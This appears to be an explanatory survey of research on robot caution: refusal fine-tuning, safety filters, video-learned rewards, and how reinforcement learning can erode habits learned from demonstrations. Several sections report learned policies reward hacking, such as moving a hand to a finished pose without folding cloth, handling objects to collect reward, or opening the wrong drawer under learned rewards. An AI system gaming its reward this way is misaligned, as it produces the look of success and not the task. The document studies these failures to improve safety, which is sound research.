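Refusal was fairly easy to add. The team fine-tuned a policy called WoG on 6,000 ordinary DROID demonstrations and 6,000 edited hazard scenes in which the correct action was not to move. Its unsafe rate fell from 98.92% to 9.67%. It did best with threats to a hand, where it moved in 0.5% of scenes, and worst with objects that might fall, where it moved in 18%. The fine-tuned policy was also worse at harmless tasks. On one simulated robot, its average success fell from 46.9% to 43.8%. On another, it fell from 73.7% to 64.1% in scenes made to match real ones and from 54.9% to 52.7% in more varied scenes.

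WoG may have learned to recognize edited images instead of danger. In training, all the hazard scenes were edited and the safe scenes weren't, so the robot could have done as well by holding still when it detected traces of editing as by holding still when a knife was near a hand. The test scenes were edited the same way. Yin and colleagues could check by using the same software to add a harmless object, such as a banana, to safe scenes and seeing whether the robot still moves.

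### How hard robots press

Contact force is a more direct measure of caution than whether a robot moves. *Gentle Manipulation Policy Learning via Demonstrations from VLM Planned Atomic Skills* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared two policies of the same design in simulation, both with touch readings as input. One learned from people controlling the simulated arm, and the other learned from computer-generated demonstrations that combined short skills, such as grasping and pulling. The robot had learned these skills by reinforcement learning with a penalty for pressing too hard, and the team kept only runs with fairly low forces. The paper also tested a third system without demonstrations, in which an image-and-text model chose the points the arm should move through and when to close the gripper.

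| Task | Average force, human demonstrations | No demonstrations | Force-penalized skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking a block | 0.81 N | 0.67 N | 0.32 N |
| Opening a box and filling it | 0.49 N | 0.48 N | 0.17 N |
| Opening a drawer and filling it | 0.93 N | Never succeeded | 0.49 N |
| Pouring out a ball | 0.20 N | 0.21 N | 0.09 N |

The policy trained on human demonstrations pressed two to three times as hard as the one trained on force-penalized skills. It was also no gentler than the system without demonstrations, so there is no sign that it learned to be gentle from people.

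However, Zhou and colleagues describe these demonstrations as low in quality, with pauses and mistakes, and the resulting policy succeeded in only 27% to 60% of attempts. Its successful runs also took more than three times as many steps as those of the other policy. Skilled operators who could feel what they were holding might have done much better. The force penalty itself still seems to have helped, because skills trained without it pressed harder and less steadily.

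Force readings can also make a robot gentler without any change in the demonstrations. In *ForceDelta-VLA*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained several policies on the same 200 demonstrations for each of nine real-robot tasks, such as plugging in a USB connector and wiping a whiteboard. In their system, a large model plans a motion about five times a second, and a small network uses recent force readings to adjust the motion between plans. Demonstrations don't show which part of a movement was a response to contact, so the team had the large model predict each movement with and without force readings, then trained the small network to predict the difference.

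The new system succeeded in 82% of trials, compared with 54% for ForceVLA, an earlier policy that also used force readings, and 47% for $\pi_{0.5}$, which had no force readings. In successful trials, the new system's peak force was about 26% lower than ForceVLA's, and it finished five to six seconds sooner. Both policies had learned from the same operators, so the difference came from how they used the force readings. Comparing only successful trials may be slightly misleading, since the new system also succeeded in trials that ForceVLA would have failed.

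In the glove experiments by Sarusi and by Adeniji and colleagues, robots also handled objects more gently when they had force data and a way to use it. Operators may well be gentle, but a robot that can't sense force, or reacts to it too slowly, has little chance of reproducing their gentleness.

### Safety filters

Engineers can also leave the policy unchanged and check its actions before the robot carries them out. A *safety filter* is a program that does this, changing an action only when it would break a safety limit. Constrained reinforcement learning instead trains the policy to respect such limits.

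Huang and colleagues used a common type of filter. Let $h$ be a measure of the gap between the robot's hand and an obstacle, and let $a$ be the action that the policy proposes. In a simple version, the filter picks the action closest to $a$ that satisfies

$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ \ge\ -k\,h$$

where $k$ is a positive constant. If $k$ is one per second, a hand 20 centimeters from the obstacle may approach at up to 20 centimeters a second, and a hand 5 centimeters away at up to 5. The gap can never fall below $h(0)\,e^{-kt}$, so it never reaches zero, provided that the sensors see the obstacle and the arm follows its commands. A filtered arm will therefore slow down near an obstacle, much as a careful person might, even if every demonstrator rushed. Anyone looking for inherited caution in a robot needs to turn off the filter first.

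No robot in these experiments collided with anything while the filter was on. But the policies trained only on demonstrations of the direct path rarely finished the task, because the filter pushed the arm into positions that no operator had recorded. More varied demonstrations largely solved this, raising the share of runs that were both successful and free of collisions.

| Demonstrations | $\pi_{0.5}$, sponge | $\pi_{0.5}$, drawer | GR00T, sponge | GR00T, drawer |
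|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path only | 5% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Varied paths, nothing in the way | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Paths around obstacles | 75% | 90% | 75% | 90% |

The benefit also carried over between tasks. When half the training data showed operators going around obstacles in the sponge task and the other half showed the drawer task done directly, $\pi_{0.5}$ closed the drawer safely in 65% of runs instead of 5%. In this arrangement, the demonstrators only have to teach the robot how to finish the task from wherever the filter leaves it. That seems much easier to learn from recordings than when to avoid something.

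Huang and colleagues' filter protects only the robot's hand. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of protection to the whole arm and whatever it is holding. Its filter builds a three-dimensional map of the workspace and solves Poisson's equation on it. The solution replaces $h$ and is a smooth function that is zero at the surface of every obstacle and positive in free space.

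They tested the filter on versions of the LIBERO tasks with added obstacles. $\pi_{0.5}$ avoided collisions in 23.1% of runs on its own and in 91.2% with the filter. When the filter did not account for the object the robot was holding, the rate fell to 76.7%. Overall task success rose from 49% to 56% with the filter, partly because collisions had been ending runs early.

The filter lowered the success rate from 49.5% to 39% in one group of tasks, where the object to pick up varied. However, it nearly doubled the share of runs that were both successful and free of collisions, from 21% to 38%. Some runs failed because the filter could only block the policy from touching an object, and the policy kept reaching for it because it had no alternative action.

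### People in the workspace

Wilkinson and colleagues also tested their filter with a person nearby. They trained $\pi_{0.5}$ on 430 obstacle-free demonstrations of putting a banana in a bowl. During one continuous trial, a person and a ball repeatedly entered the robot's workspace. The robot kept clear of both, resumed when the space was free, and completed the task twice. The policy produced 16 actions at a time, but the filter checked the robot's motion 150 times a second, so the robot could respond to a hand that appeared partway through a batch of actions.

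The team didn't repeat the trial without the filter, so we can't tell from it how the policy alone would have behaved around the person. The best comparison is the waste-sorting robot of Song and colleagues. It had learned from its operators to pull back when someone came close, but the researchers didn't count how often it pulled back successfully.

Wilkinson and colleagues' safety filter can't protect people its sensors don't detect, and if a hand approaches fast enough, the arm may be unable to avoid it within its speed limit. The filter also has no information about what the robot is holding beyond the object's shape, so it would treat a cup of boiling water the same as a cup of cold water.

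Ahmed, Akash and Begum (2026), in *To Do or Not to Do*, argue that safety limits are hard to extract from demonstrations because they depend on context. They give the example of spilled liquid, which is a serious danger in an older person's home but may matter less in a factory. They instead define safety as reliable success, and their filter keeps the robot in positions from which its camera can see and recognize the goal. This raised one real robot's success rate from about 60% to about 86%. Under this definition, a robot that reliably delivers a glass counts as safe even if it carries the glass over someone's lap.

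External filters are best suited to hazards that engineers can measure and specify, such as a collision with a visible object. They work with obstacles that no operator ever encountered, and engineers can test and adjust them without retraining the policy. They are less suited to social norms, such as how much space to leave around a person. A filter that only prevents contact treats a person's face like any other obstacle and may let a glass the robot is carrying pass a centimeter from it. Engineers could set a wider gap for people, but they would then be choosing the distance themselves instead of having the policy learn it from the demonstrators' habits.

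## What rewards learned from human video measure

Instead of writing down every safety limit, engineers can try to learn part of a robot's goal from recordings of people, as a reward prior, then train the robot to score well through practice. In principle, this could pass on caution that behavior cloning misses, because the reward also scores actions no demonstrator took, and the robot can score well without a human hand. But most rewards learned from video measure only progress toward finishing the task, so a glass that lands on the table with a bang scores as well as one set down gently.

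### Recognizing the task

One simple construction is a classifier that compares two videos. Annie Chen, Suraj Nair and Chelsea Finn published a well-known version, DVD, in 2021. It estimates the probability that two videos show the same task. The robot's reward is this probability for its own video and a person's:

$$r = P(\text{same task}\mid \text{robot video},\ \text{human video})$$

The classifier learned from short, labeled clips of people handling everyday objects, plus a smaller set of robot clips. Two clips with the same label count as a match even if one person was careful and the other was in a hurry, so training teaches the classifier to ignore differences in manner that the labels don't capture. The labels distinguish putting an object onto something from dropping it there, so a classifier of this kind could score a dropped glass lower than one that was put down, but they don't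 distinguish carrying a glass around someone from carrying it over their lap.

### Counting down to the goal

Time is a cheaper source of labels, since every frame of a video is a known distance from the end. VIP, which Ma and colleagues published in 2022, charges one point for each frame until the task is done. As Verghese and Atkeson (2026), in *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning*, explain, the value of frame $t$ in a video of $T$ frames is then minus the number of frames left:

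$$V(\text{frame}_t) = -(T-t)$$

A network learns to place images in an abstract space where the distance between an image and the goal image represents the time remaining. The robot's reward at each step is the decrease in this distance. VIP learned from first-person videos of people. LIV, a later method also trained on human video, accepts a goal in words. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used LIV as a reward and scored the last frame of each run as $(1+c)/2$, where $c$ measures how well the frame matches the instruction, from $-1$ to 1.

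If the reward at each step is the rise in value from the previous frame, the rewards over a run add up to the value of the last frame minus the value of the first. A gentle placement and a drop that end in the same picture therefore receive the same total, and the drop receives it sooner. If the drop spills liquid, the last frames will differ, but the spill lowers the total only if the network has learned to assign lower values to frames that show spills, and videos of people succeeding rarely include them.

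A countdown also handles waiting badly. Suppose a demonstrator holds the glass still for three seconds while the sitter takes the salt. The pause's only effect on the labels is to place all earlier frames three seconds further from the goal and so lower those frames' values, although the glass was just as close to the table. Verghese and Atkeson treat such pauses as errors in the data, which is reasonable for a method that measures progress. But the demonstrator paused out of consideration for the sitter, and a robot gains no reward for waiting in the same situation.

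### Frame order

Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *TimeRewarder*, do without a picture of the goal. Their network takes two frames of a video, $u$ and $v$, and predicts how far apart they are as a fraction of the whole:

$$d_{uv}=\frac{v-u}{T-1}$$

The distance $d$ is negative if $v$ comes before $u$. During practice, the robot's reward is the predicted $d$ between one frame and the next, plus a bonus for success. Training on reversed pairs teaches the network to give negative scores when a robot undoes its progress.

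In a 200-frame recording of someone carrying the glass, each frame is worth 1/199, or about 0.005. If people take 20 frames, or two seconds, to lower the glass onto the table, the descent is worth about 0.1. A robot that drops the glass in two frames produces the same overall change, so an accurate network would give it about 0.05 per frame. The total is the same, but reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards. At a discount of 1% per step, the drop earns 9% more for the descent, and the success bonus is worth 20% more because it arrives 18 steps earlier. The formula does include the human pace, but a robot moving at twice that pace earns twice the reward per step.

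Backing away also lowers the reward. The waste-sorting robot that Song and colleagues trained to pull its arms back from people would get negative scores as it retreated and recover them as it returned, so the net effect would be lost time. Liu and colleagues also point out that their method is weak on back-and-forth movement, because a single frame may look the same on the way in and on the way out. If the same picture appears four steps from the goal and again one step from it, the network predicts a value in between.

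In their main experiments, the network learned from 100 videos per task of a simulated robot running a hand-written program, with no human video. The resulting reward gave better results than rival methods on nine of ten tasks. For three of the tasks, the team also recorded 20 videos of people. Human video alone led to low success rates, as did a single simulated demonstration, but the two together worked much better.

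### Motion of the object

Verghese and Atkeson drop the countdown and score each small movement separately. They collected videos of a task from Ego4D and from Epic-Kitchens, a set of first-person kitchen recordings, and tracked a grid of points on the objects involved. A network then learned to predict where each point would move next. The robot's reward at each step is the agreement between the predicted motion $p$ and the observed motion $m$:

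$$r_t=\text{average over points of}\ \max\!\left(\frac{p\cdot m}{\lVert p\rVert\,\lVert m\rVert},\ 0\right)$$

The fraction is 1 when a point moves in exactly the predicted direction and 0 when it moves at right angles to it. Dividing by the two lengths removes any information about distance. If people would lower the glass by two pixels between frames, the fraction is 1 whether the robot lowers it by two pixels or forty.

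In early tests, the robot kept handling the objects to collect more reward instead of completing the task, which would have ended the run. Verghese and Atkeson fixed this by subtracting one from the reward at every step, so that it ranged from $-1$ to 0. This favors speed. With an average agreement of 0.9, the robot loses 2 points on a 20-step descent and 0.2 on a two-step drop. Waiting is penalized most, because a glass that isn't moving agrees with no prediction and the robot loses a full point per step. At ten steps a second, roughly the speed of their robot, it would lose 30 points by holding still for three seconds while the sitter reaches across.

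The team also removed training frames in which no point moved by at least half a pixel. A head-mounted camera is rarely that still, so most of the removed frames were probably duplicates, but the filter would also remove frames in which a person stands motionless with a glass.

The reward worked well for getting tasks done. A robot arm started with a policy trained on 10 demonstrations, practiced for 100 runs with each reward, and then attempted each task 20 times. The table gives success rates averaged over three repetitions of the training.

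| Task | Before practice | After practice with VIP | After practice with object motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a microwave | 45% | 23% | 77% |
| Folding a cloth | 45% | 8% | 73% |
| Wiping a counter | 40% | 22% | 57% |

VIP made the robot worse, apparently because a task can look finished in an image when nothing has happened. In one repetition of the cloth task, the robot skipped the cloth and moved its hand straight to where a hand would be at the end of the fold. In the microwave task, VIP gave some reward to a run in which the robot missed the handle and pulled back anyway. The object-motion reward avoids this kind of reward hacking because it requires the object to move. But it tracks only the objects in the task, so the sitter's elbow affects the score only if the glass hits it.

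### Rewards for moving like a person

Some rewards do score manner directly. They come largely from computer animation, and engineers now use them to train humanoid robots to walk, run and dance. In *motion tracking*, the robot follows a particular recording of a person. A simple form of the reward is

$$r_t=\exp\!\Big(-k\sum_j\lVert q_{j,t}-\hat q_{j,t}\rVert^2\Big)$$

where $q_{j,t}$ is the position of joint $j$ at time $t$ and $\hat q_{j,t}$ is its position in the recording. With $k=2$, an elbow that is half a radian, or 29 degrees, out of place lowers the score from 1 to 0.61. Timing counts because the comparison is made moment by moment. If the person took two seconds to lower the glass, a robot whose arm reaches the bottom after a fifth of a second will be in the wrong pose for most of the remaining time.

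An *adversarial motion prior* rewards movement that resembles a collection of recordings, without requiring the robot to follow any one of them. Peng and colleagues introduced it for animated characters in 2021. A second network, the *discriminator*, looks at pairs of successive body positions and learns to output 1 for pairs from recorded people and $-1$ for pairs from the robot. The robot earns

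$$r_t=\max\!\left(0,\ 1-\tfrac14\,(D_t-1)^2\right)$$

where $D_t$ is the discriminator's output. A movement that the discriminator can't tell from a person's earns 1, and an obviously robotic one earns 0. Engineers add this to a reward for the task, with a weight on each. In *TimeRewarder*, Liu and colleagues note that training against a discriminator can be unstable, since both networks keep changing.

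These rewards can pass on posture, rhythm, smoothness and pace, including habits that are hard to write as a formula. A humanoid trained with one could learn to carry a glass of water with its elbows in and without jerking. However, the usual versions compare only bodies, so they contain no information about the water, the grip on the glass or anyone else in the room.

This matters most for caution around people. If the recordings include both brisk and slow walking, the discriminator accepts either as human, so a robot that walks briskly past the sitter still gets the full style score. The people in the recordings may have walked slowly only when someone was near, but the discriminator can't learn that from body positions alone. Motion tracking preserves the slow part, but always at the same point in the recording, even if the sitter has moved to another chair. An engineer could leave out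 the brisk recordings, but the robot would then always be slow, like the volunteer in the glass experiments who was careful with everything.

### What Robometer and RoboReward learned from

The newest visual rewards are general-purpose models that take a video and a written instruction and can score many tasks without further training. Most of their training data shows robots, although people sometimes describe these models as learned from human video.

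*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) used 1,059,370 recordings. Only 37,030 (3.5%) came from a dataset of purely human video, and another 35,902 came from datasets that pair people with robots. The rest show robots, mostly in successful demonstrations. About 13% of the total came from datasets that include failed attempts. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) used 45,072 training examples, all from robots. People teleoperated many of these robots, so human habits could still have reached both models.

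Robometer learned to predict progress as $t/T$, the fraction of a successful recording that has passed. It also learned to judge which of two videos better completes an instruction, which let it learn from failed attempts that had no progress labels. Liang and colleagues cut every video to eight frames so that the model couldn't use length as a sign of quality. This was sensible, since a longer video isn't necessarily better, but it also removed most of the information about pace. Eight frames spread evenly over a 20-second carry are almost three seconds apart, so a drop could easily happen between two of them.

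RoboReward scores each run from 1 to 5 based on its final state. A 5 means the final state meets every requirement of the instruction, however the robot got there.

Both models are useful for training robots. With at most 45 minutes of practice on a real arm, Robometer raised one policy's success rate from 20% to 85%, and the policy learned to avoid collisions it had made before. The collisions had presumably been causing failures, so avoiding them raised the score. RoboReward raised success on two real tasks from 5% to 50% and from 10% to 80%. When a person judged each run instead of RoboReward, success reached 75% and 90%.

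### Opening the wrong drawer

A reward that overlooks part of a task may do little harm until a robot trains on it for thousands of attempts. Luo and colleagues tested this with a simulated arm that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The initial policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts, and in another 14.1% it pulled the upper drawer further out instead. They trained copies of this policy with different rewards, for 5,040 attempts each.

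| Reward during practice | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-drawer failures (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True completion, from the simulator | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The 1.6-point change could easily be chance. Training with the true reward therefore made the robot better at the task, while training with either learned reward also made it more likely to make a mistake that resembles the task.

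The same thing happened on a real robot arm. Luo and colleagues ran the simulation-trained policies on it without further training, for 120 attempts per condition. The initial policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of attempts, the policies trained with Robometer in 24.2%, and those trained with true completion in 10.0%. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with true completion.

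The success rate with Robometer looked good, and checking the reward model's overall accuracy would have done little to reveal its difficulty recognizing wrong-drawer runs as failures. Given a random success and a random failure by the initial policy, Robometer scored the success higher 85% of the time. Most of those failures were easy to recognize because the arm achieved very little. When the failure was a wrong-drawer run, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Liang and colleagues had already found that RoboReward gave high scores for moving the wrong object, and Luo and colleagues found the same problem in their own model.

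By the earlier formula for training with a KL penalty, an outcome becomes more common, at least at first, if its average reward is higher than that of the runs it can replace. Successes by the initial policy averaged 0.64 and wrong-drawer runs 0.61, while the average over all runs was 0.32, which implies that the remaining failures averaged about 0.18. Practice turned some of these low-scoring failures into successes and others into wrong-drawer runs, even though Robometer scored successes slightly higher.

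Luo and colleagues used this explanation to make predictions about a second task, in which the robot had to stack a red cube and leave another cube alone. The initial policy chose a cube mainly by its position, so it sometimes stacked the wrong one. Before training, they compared the average scores of the two outcomes in three arrangements of the cubes and predicted that wrong-cube stacks would increase in one of them. With training, these stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and disappeared in the other two. The method was right in all nine such comparisons across the two tasks, and the team made seven of the predictions before training.

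Robometer and RoboReward learned mostly or entirely from robot data, so these results don't show a flaw in human video itself. But Luo and colleagues also tested LIV, which learned from human video, with a simpler training method. Wrong-object failures increased in 11 of the 20 training runs that used this method, including some with LIV. The likely cause is that the reward responds more to the type of action than to the object named in the instruction, which can happen with either robot data or human video.

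The same reasoning applies to careless deliveries. Suppose a robot delivers the glass gently in 15% of attempts, delivers it roughly in 5%, and fails in the other 80%. The reward is 0.6 for either kind of delivery and 0.2 for a failure. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta=0.4$, the best policy delivers gently in about 30% of attempts and roughly in about 10%. The success rate rises from 20% to about 40%, but three quarters of deliveries are still gentle, as before, so the number of rough deliveries also doubles.

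### Putting the other drawers back

Luo and colleagues found a fix that needs no human labels. After each simulated run, they returned every object that the instruction didn't name to its starting position, rendered the pictures again, and scored the new version with Robometer. If a run had opened only the upper drawer, the new pictures showed an unchanged cabinet. With this reward, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9, about the same as when the reward was true completion. On the real arm, the resulting policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of attempts and succeeded in 18.3%.

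The benefit came from the reset, since rendering the scene again without moving anything back didn't help. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any other object moved, failed on the drawer task because successful runs also nudged the other drawers.

The method needs a simulator that can move objects back, though the trained policy can then run on a real robot. It also hides side effects from the reward, which is a drawback for anyone who wants the robot to be cautious. If the robot knocks over the sitter's cup while delivering the glass, the re-rendered pictures show the cup upright, and the run receives full reward. The repaired reward no longer encourages the robot to move the wrong object, but it doesn't penalize the damage. An engineer could score the original scene separately for spills and collisions, but would first have to decide which ones matter.

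### Rewards that arrive too early

Some engineers ask a general image-and-text model, without special training, whether a video shows success. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) found in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* that such a model judged 26.1% of unfinished clips to be successful on a simulated task of picking up a can and placing it in a container. It often gave the reward as soon as the robot had picked up the can. On another task, fitting a nut onto a peg, the robot learned to collect more and more reward without ever completing the task.

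Demo2Reward tries to fix this by rewriting the instruction. A second model looks at a few demonstrations and the first model's mistakes on them, then proposes a more precise wording. The method keeps the new wording if it reduces errors, weighting false successes 100 times as heavily as missed ones. For the can, the rate of false successes fell to zero, but the share of real successes the model recognized also fell, from 100% to 68.8%. On a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot, policies trained with the rewritten instruction did about as well as those trained with a hand-built measure of success.

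The rewritten instructions mostly add visible details, such as whether a mug is fully under a coffee machine. Some also list things to ignore, such as slight misalignment. An engineer could try adding "without passing over anyone's lap", but Demo2Reward tests wordings only by how well they separate finished from unfinished clips of successful demonstrations. If all the demonstrators were careful, a wording that mentions care would score no better than one that doesn't, so the search would not select for it.

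### Scoring how far things move

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Dream2Reward*, address a related weakness of progress rewards, which can stay high after a robot drops or flings an object near its destination. They trained their model only on positive examples, from EgoDex's videos of people at tables and from the Open X-Embodiment robot data. Given the last few frames and the instruction, it predicts how the picture should change over the next half second in a successful run. The reward compares this predicted change $p$ with the actual change $m$:

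$$r=\cos(p,m)\cdot g-0.3\,(1-g),\qquad g=\min\!\left(\frac{\lVert m\rVert}{\lVert p\rVert},\ \frac{\lVert p\rVert}{\lVert m\rVert}\right)$$

The cosine measures whether the change goes in the right direction, as in Verghese and Atkeson's reward. The new factor $g$ equals 1 when the change is as large as expected and falls when it is too large or too small. If people take two seconds to lower a glass, the glass should cover about a quarter of the distance in half a second. A dropped glass covers the whole distance in that time, four times as much as expected.

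| Movement in half a second, in the right direction | $g$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| As far as expected | 1 | 1.00 |
| Half as far, or twice as far | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Four times as far | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| None | 0 | −0.30 |

Of the visual rewards described here, this one comes closest to giving a gentle placement a higher score than a drop. The figures are only illustrative, because the model measures change in abstract image features rather than in centimeters. It may also have learned different speeds for people and robots. If so, its robot speed would reflect that of teleoperators, some of whom were slow because of their controls.

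On 400 recordings from real tabletop tasks, Dream2Reward ranked a random successful run above a random failed one 95% of the time, compared with 93% for Robometer and 41% for Robo-Dopamine, another progress-based model. In simulation, robots that practiced with Dream2Reward learned to close a drawer and a microwave almost every time, while those that practiced with Robo-Dopamine learned neither. On the microwave task, the versions of the policy that Robo-Dopamine scored highest succeeded in only 0.5% of attempts. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to Robo-Dopamine, which Liang and colleagues describe as designed to work with a picture of the goal and some tuning for each task. Luo and colleagues didn't test Dream2Reward on their drawer task, so we don't know whether it would avoid that error. Dream2Reward does respond to the instruction, since its ranking accuracy fell from 95% to 80%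 when the instruction was removed.

The last row of the table shows a problem for robots that work near people. A robot that stops because a child has reached for the glass gets $-0.30$, less than it would get for dropping the glass. The model could learn to expect a pause if its training videos showed people waiting in similar scenes, but dataset builders often remove such moments. Even if it did learn this, a motionless scene would score about zero, because there is no direction of change to match.

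## What reinforcement learning changes in a policy trained on demonstrations

A robot that learned from human demonstrations to lower a full glass gently can lose that habit during later reinforcement learning. The reward may be higher for faster placement. The robot may find a new method, such as sliding the glass, that doesn't involve lowering it. Or the habit may fade because the situations that call for it rarely occur during training. These causes need different remedies, but most studies report only how often and how quickly the robot succeeds, which isn't enough to tell them apart.

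### A penalty for every step

RECAP, the method that Amin and colleagues at Physical Intelligence used to train $\pi^*_{0.6}$ in November 2025, has a reward that favors speed. At step $t$ of a run, the robot receives

$$r_t=\begin{cases}0 & \text{at the last step of a successful run}\\ -C & \text{at the last step of a failed run}\\ -1 & \text{at every other step}\end{cases}$$

where $C$ is a large constant. A second network, the *value function* $V$, looks at the scene and predicts the total reward still to come. In a run that is going well, this is minus the number of steps left. During practice, RECAP computes the advantage of an action by looking 50 steps ahead:

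$$A_t=\sum_{k=0}^{49} r_{t+k}\ +\ V(\text{seen}_{t+50})-V(\text{seen}_t)$$

The arms follow 50 commands a second, so this covers about one second of work. The advantage is positive if the robot got further in that second than the value function predicted. Suppose the robot is carrying the glass, and in some runs the sitter reaches across the table for three seconds.

| What the robot does in one second | Predicted steps left | Advantage |
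|---|---|---|
| Moves at the expected pace, with nobody in the way | Fall by 50 | 0 |
| Moves twice as fast, with nobody in the way | Fall by 100 | +50 |
| Waits, when the value function didn't expect a wait | Stay the same | −50 |
| Waits, when the value function expected it | Fall by 50 | 0 |
| Pushes past the sitter, when the value function expected a wait | Fall by 200 | +150 |

If the value function had been trained on data from people who waited, it would no longer penalize the robot for waiting, but it would also make pushing past the sitter look like a bigger gain.

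RECAP adds the label "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to the policy's input, depending on whether the advantage is above a threshold, and trains the policy to predict the action that followed. When the robot is working, the label is always positive. The team usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the data from practice counted as positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, they lowered the share to 10% because good demonstrations had produced a reliable but slow policy.

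The failure penalty helps keep the robot cautious to some extent, and people decide when it applies. Human raters judged each run on several aspects of quality, and the team combined these judgments into a single success label. In the espresso task, a run failed if the robot spilled the coffee, dropped the metal filter holder or took more than 200 seconds. The penalty therefore discouraged any spill that a rater would notice, but it did not discourage the robot from getting too close to someone standing nearby. An engineer could fairly easily add "came too close to a person" to the raters' list, but it is harder to make the same change to a reward model that has already learned to score progress.

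Even a large penalty leaves room for some risk. Suppose $C$ is 10,000, equal to 200 seconds of steps, and dropping the glass instead of lowering it saves four seconds, or 200 steps. Dropping then earns more reward on average if it causes a failure less than once in 50 attempts. The labels may protect even less against risk, because they don't record how bad a failure was. If one drop in ten spills, lowering the glass clearly earns more reward on average, but the other nine drops can still get the positive label because they finish faster than predicted.

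Practice with RECAP more than doubled the number of successful runs per hour and roughly halved the failure rate, both in making espresso and in a laundry task with many types of clothing. The robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. With T-shirts and shorts, the success rate rose above 90% after one round of practice, and the second round mainly made the robot faster. Runs per hour don't show whether the arms moved faster or just made fewer false starts, and Amin and colleagues didn't report arm speed, contact force or distance from people.

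Engineers can strengthen the effect of the positive label while the robot is working by exaggerating the difference between the actions the policy predicts with and without the label. High settings can make the robot's motions too aggressive, so the team used moderate ones.

### When fewer steps count as better motion

*FORCE* (Zhang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gain in speed. The team first trained a policy for a real robot arm on demonstrations, then let it practice without human help. The table compares behavior cloning with the final policy.

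| Task | Success, cloned | Success, after practice | Steps, cloned | Steps, after practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up a cup | 35% | 90% | 134.5 | 36.4 |
| Opening a drawer | 35% | 100% | 57.4 | 38.2 |
| Inserting a USB plug | 75% | 100% | 44.5 | 16.0 |
| Picking up corn | 40% | 100% | 142.3 | 52.4 |
| Stacking a cube | 40% | 100% | 155.2 | 46.2 |
| Cleaning a board | 45% | 100% | 142.6 | 44.3 |
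| Average | 45.0% | 98.3% | 112.8 | 38.9 |

Zhang and colleagues treat the lower number of steps as a sign of better motion. They describe the cloned policies as "hesitant", with jitters and small loops whenever the scene differed slightly from the demonstrations. Much of the lost time probably went to these movements, which don't make anyone safer. If the averages include failed runs, some of the drop in steps also reflects fewer failures.

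The USB task is harder to interpret. The cloned policy already succeeded three times out of four, yet reinforcement learning cut the number of steps by almost two thirds. The robot may have stopped fumbling, or it may have begun forcing the connector in instead of feeling its way. Force readings would show which happened, but the study reports only success and steps.

Training for success should preserve care that the task depends on. Oh and colleagues' block-moving robot failed more often when every phase was sped up equally, so training it for success would have rewarded slowing down again. Such training would also teach a robot to keep a full glass upright if raters counted spills as failures. But it may not preserve slowing down near the seated person's elbow, because a robot that rushes past will usually still deliver the glass.

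### Methods that nobody demonstrated

Reinforcement learning can also lead a policy to replace the demonstrated method with a new one. *SimpleVLA-RL* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) describes an example, called "pushcut", from a simulated task. In the demonstrations, the robot picked up a can, carried it and set it down beside a pot. After practice with a reward for success, the policy pushed the can into place instead.

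Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *VLA Model Post-Training via Action-Chunked PPO and Self Behavior Cloning*, saw something similar when a simulated robot had to close a drawer. The cloned policy moved to the handle first, as in the demonstrations, but after reinforcement learning it skipped the handle and pushed the drawer shut. Success stayed close to 100%, while the average length of the fastest tenth of runs fell from 78 steps to 18. In a window-opening task, the robot learned to go straight to the handle instead of raising its arm first, which cut the steps by nearly half.

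A scripted program produced these demonstrations, but reinforcement learning could also remove a habit that a human demonstrator had a reason for. Someone closing a drawer by its handle can pull it back if a child's fingers are in the gap, while a robot pushing on the front can only stop.

Methods learned through reinforcement learning aren't always more dangerous than the demonstrated ones. A robot that slides a full glass along the table instead of carrying it can't drop it on anyone, though it may tip the glass or knock something else over. Demonstrations of carrying contain few examples of how gently people push, and a reward for success alone won't teach the robot to push gently.

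### Habits that fade without practice

A policy can lose a behavior it learned from demonstrations even when the reward doesn't discourage it. The same network parameters control the robot in every situation, so changing them to improve its behavior in common situations can also change what it does in rare ones. If the rare situations never come up during reinforcement learning, nothing corrects the change.

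*Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) is a well-known early example from the video game Minecraft. It trained a policy on about 70,000 hours of online videos of people playing, after software had inferred the players' key presses and mouse movements from the images. It then used reinforcement learning to train the policy to make a diamond pickaxe, which requires a long series of simpler items, and gave a reward for each new item.

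During reinforcement learning, a KL penalty kept the policy close to its pretrained version. With the penalty, the policy made an iron pickaxe in more than 80% of ten-minute games and a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. People with the same goal and time limit made them in 57% and 12% of games. Without the penalty, progress stopped after about 100,000 games, and the policy made only the earliest items, such as planks and crafting tables. Baker and colleagues think that, while still learning to chop wood, the policy lost the ability to make a wooden pickaxe before that skill could earn any reward.

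Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues reproduced the effect with a simulated robot arm in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024). The arm had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull out a peg and push an object around a wall, in that order. Its pretrained policy could do the last two tasks but not the first two. While learning the first two, it forgot the last two, and in the end pretraining gave it virtually no advantage over starting from scratch.

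In both cases the forgotten skills would eventually have earned a reward, so losing them lowered the score, and further practice could in principle restore them. A loss of caution around people is harder to notice. Engineers have good reason to keep people away from a robot that is learning by trial and error, so it may make thousands of attempts with nobody nearby. If it loses the habit of slowing down near people during that time, its score doesn't change, and the first sign could be a collision after the robot has left the lab.

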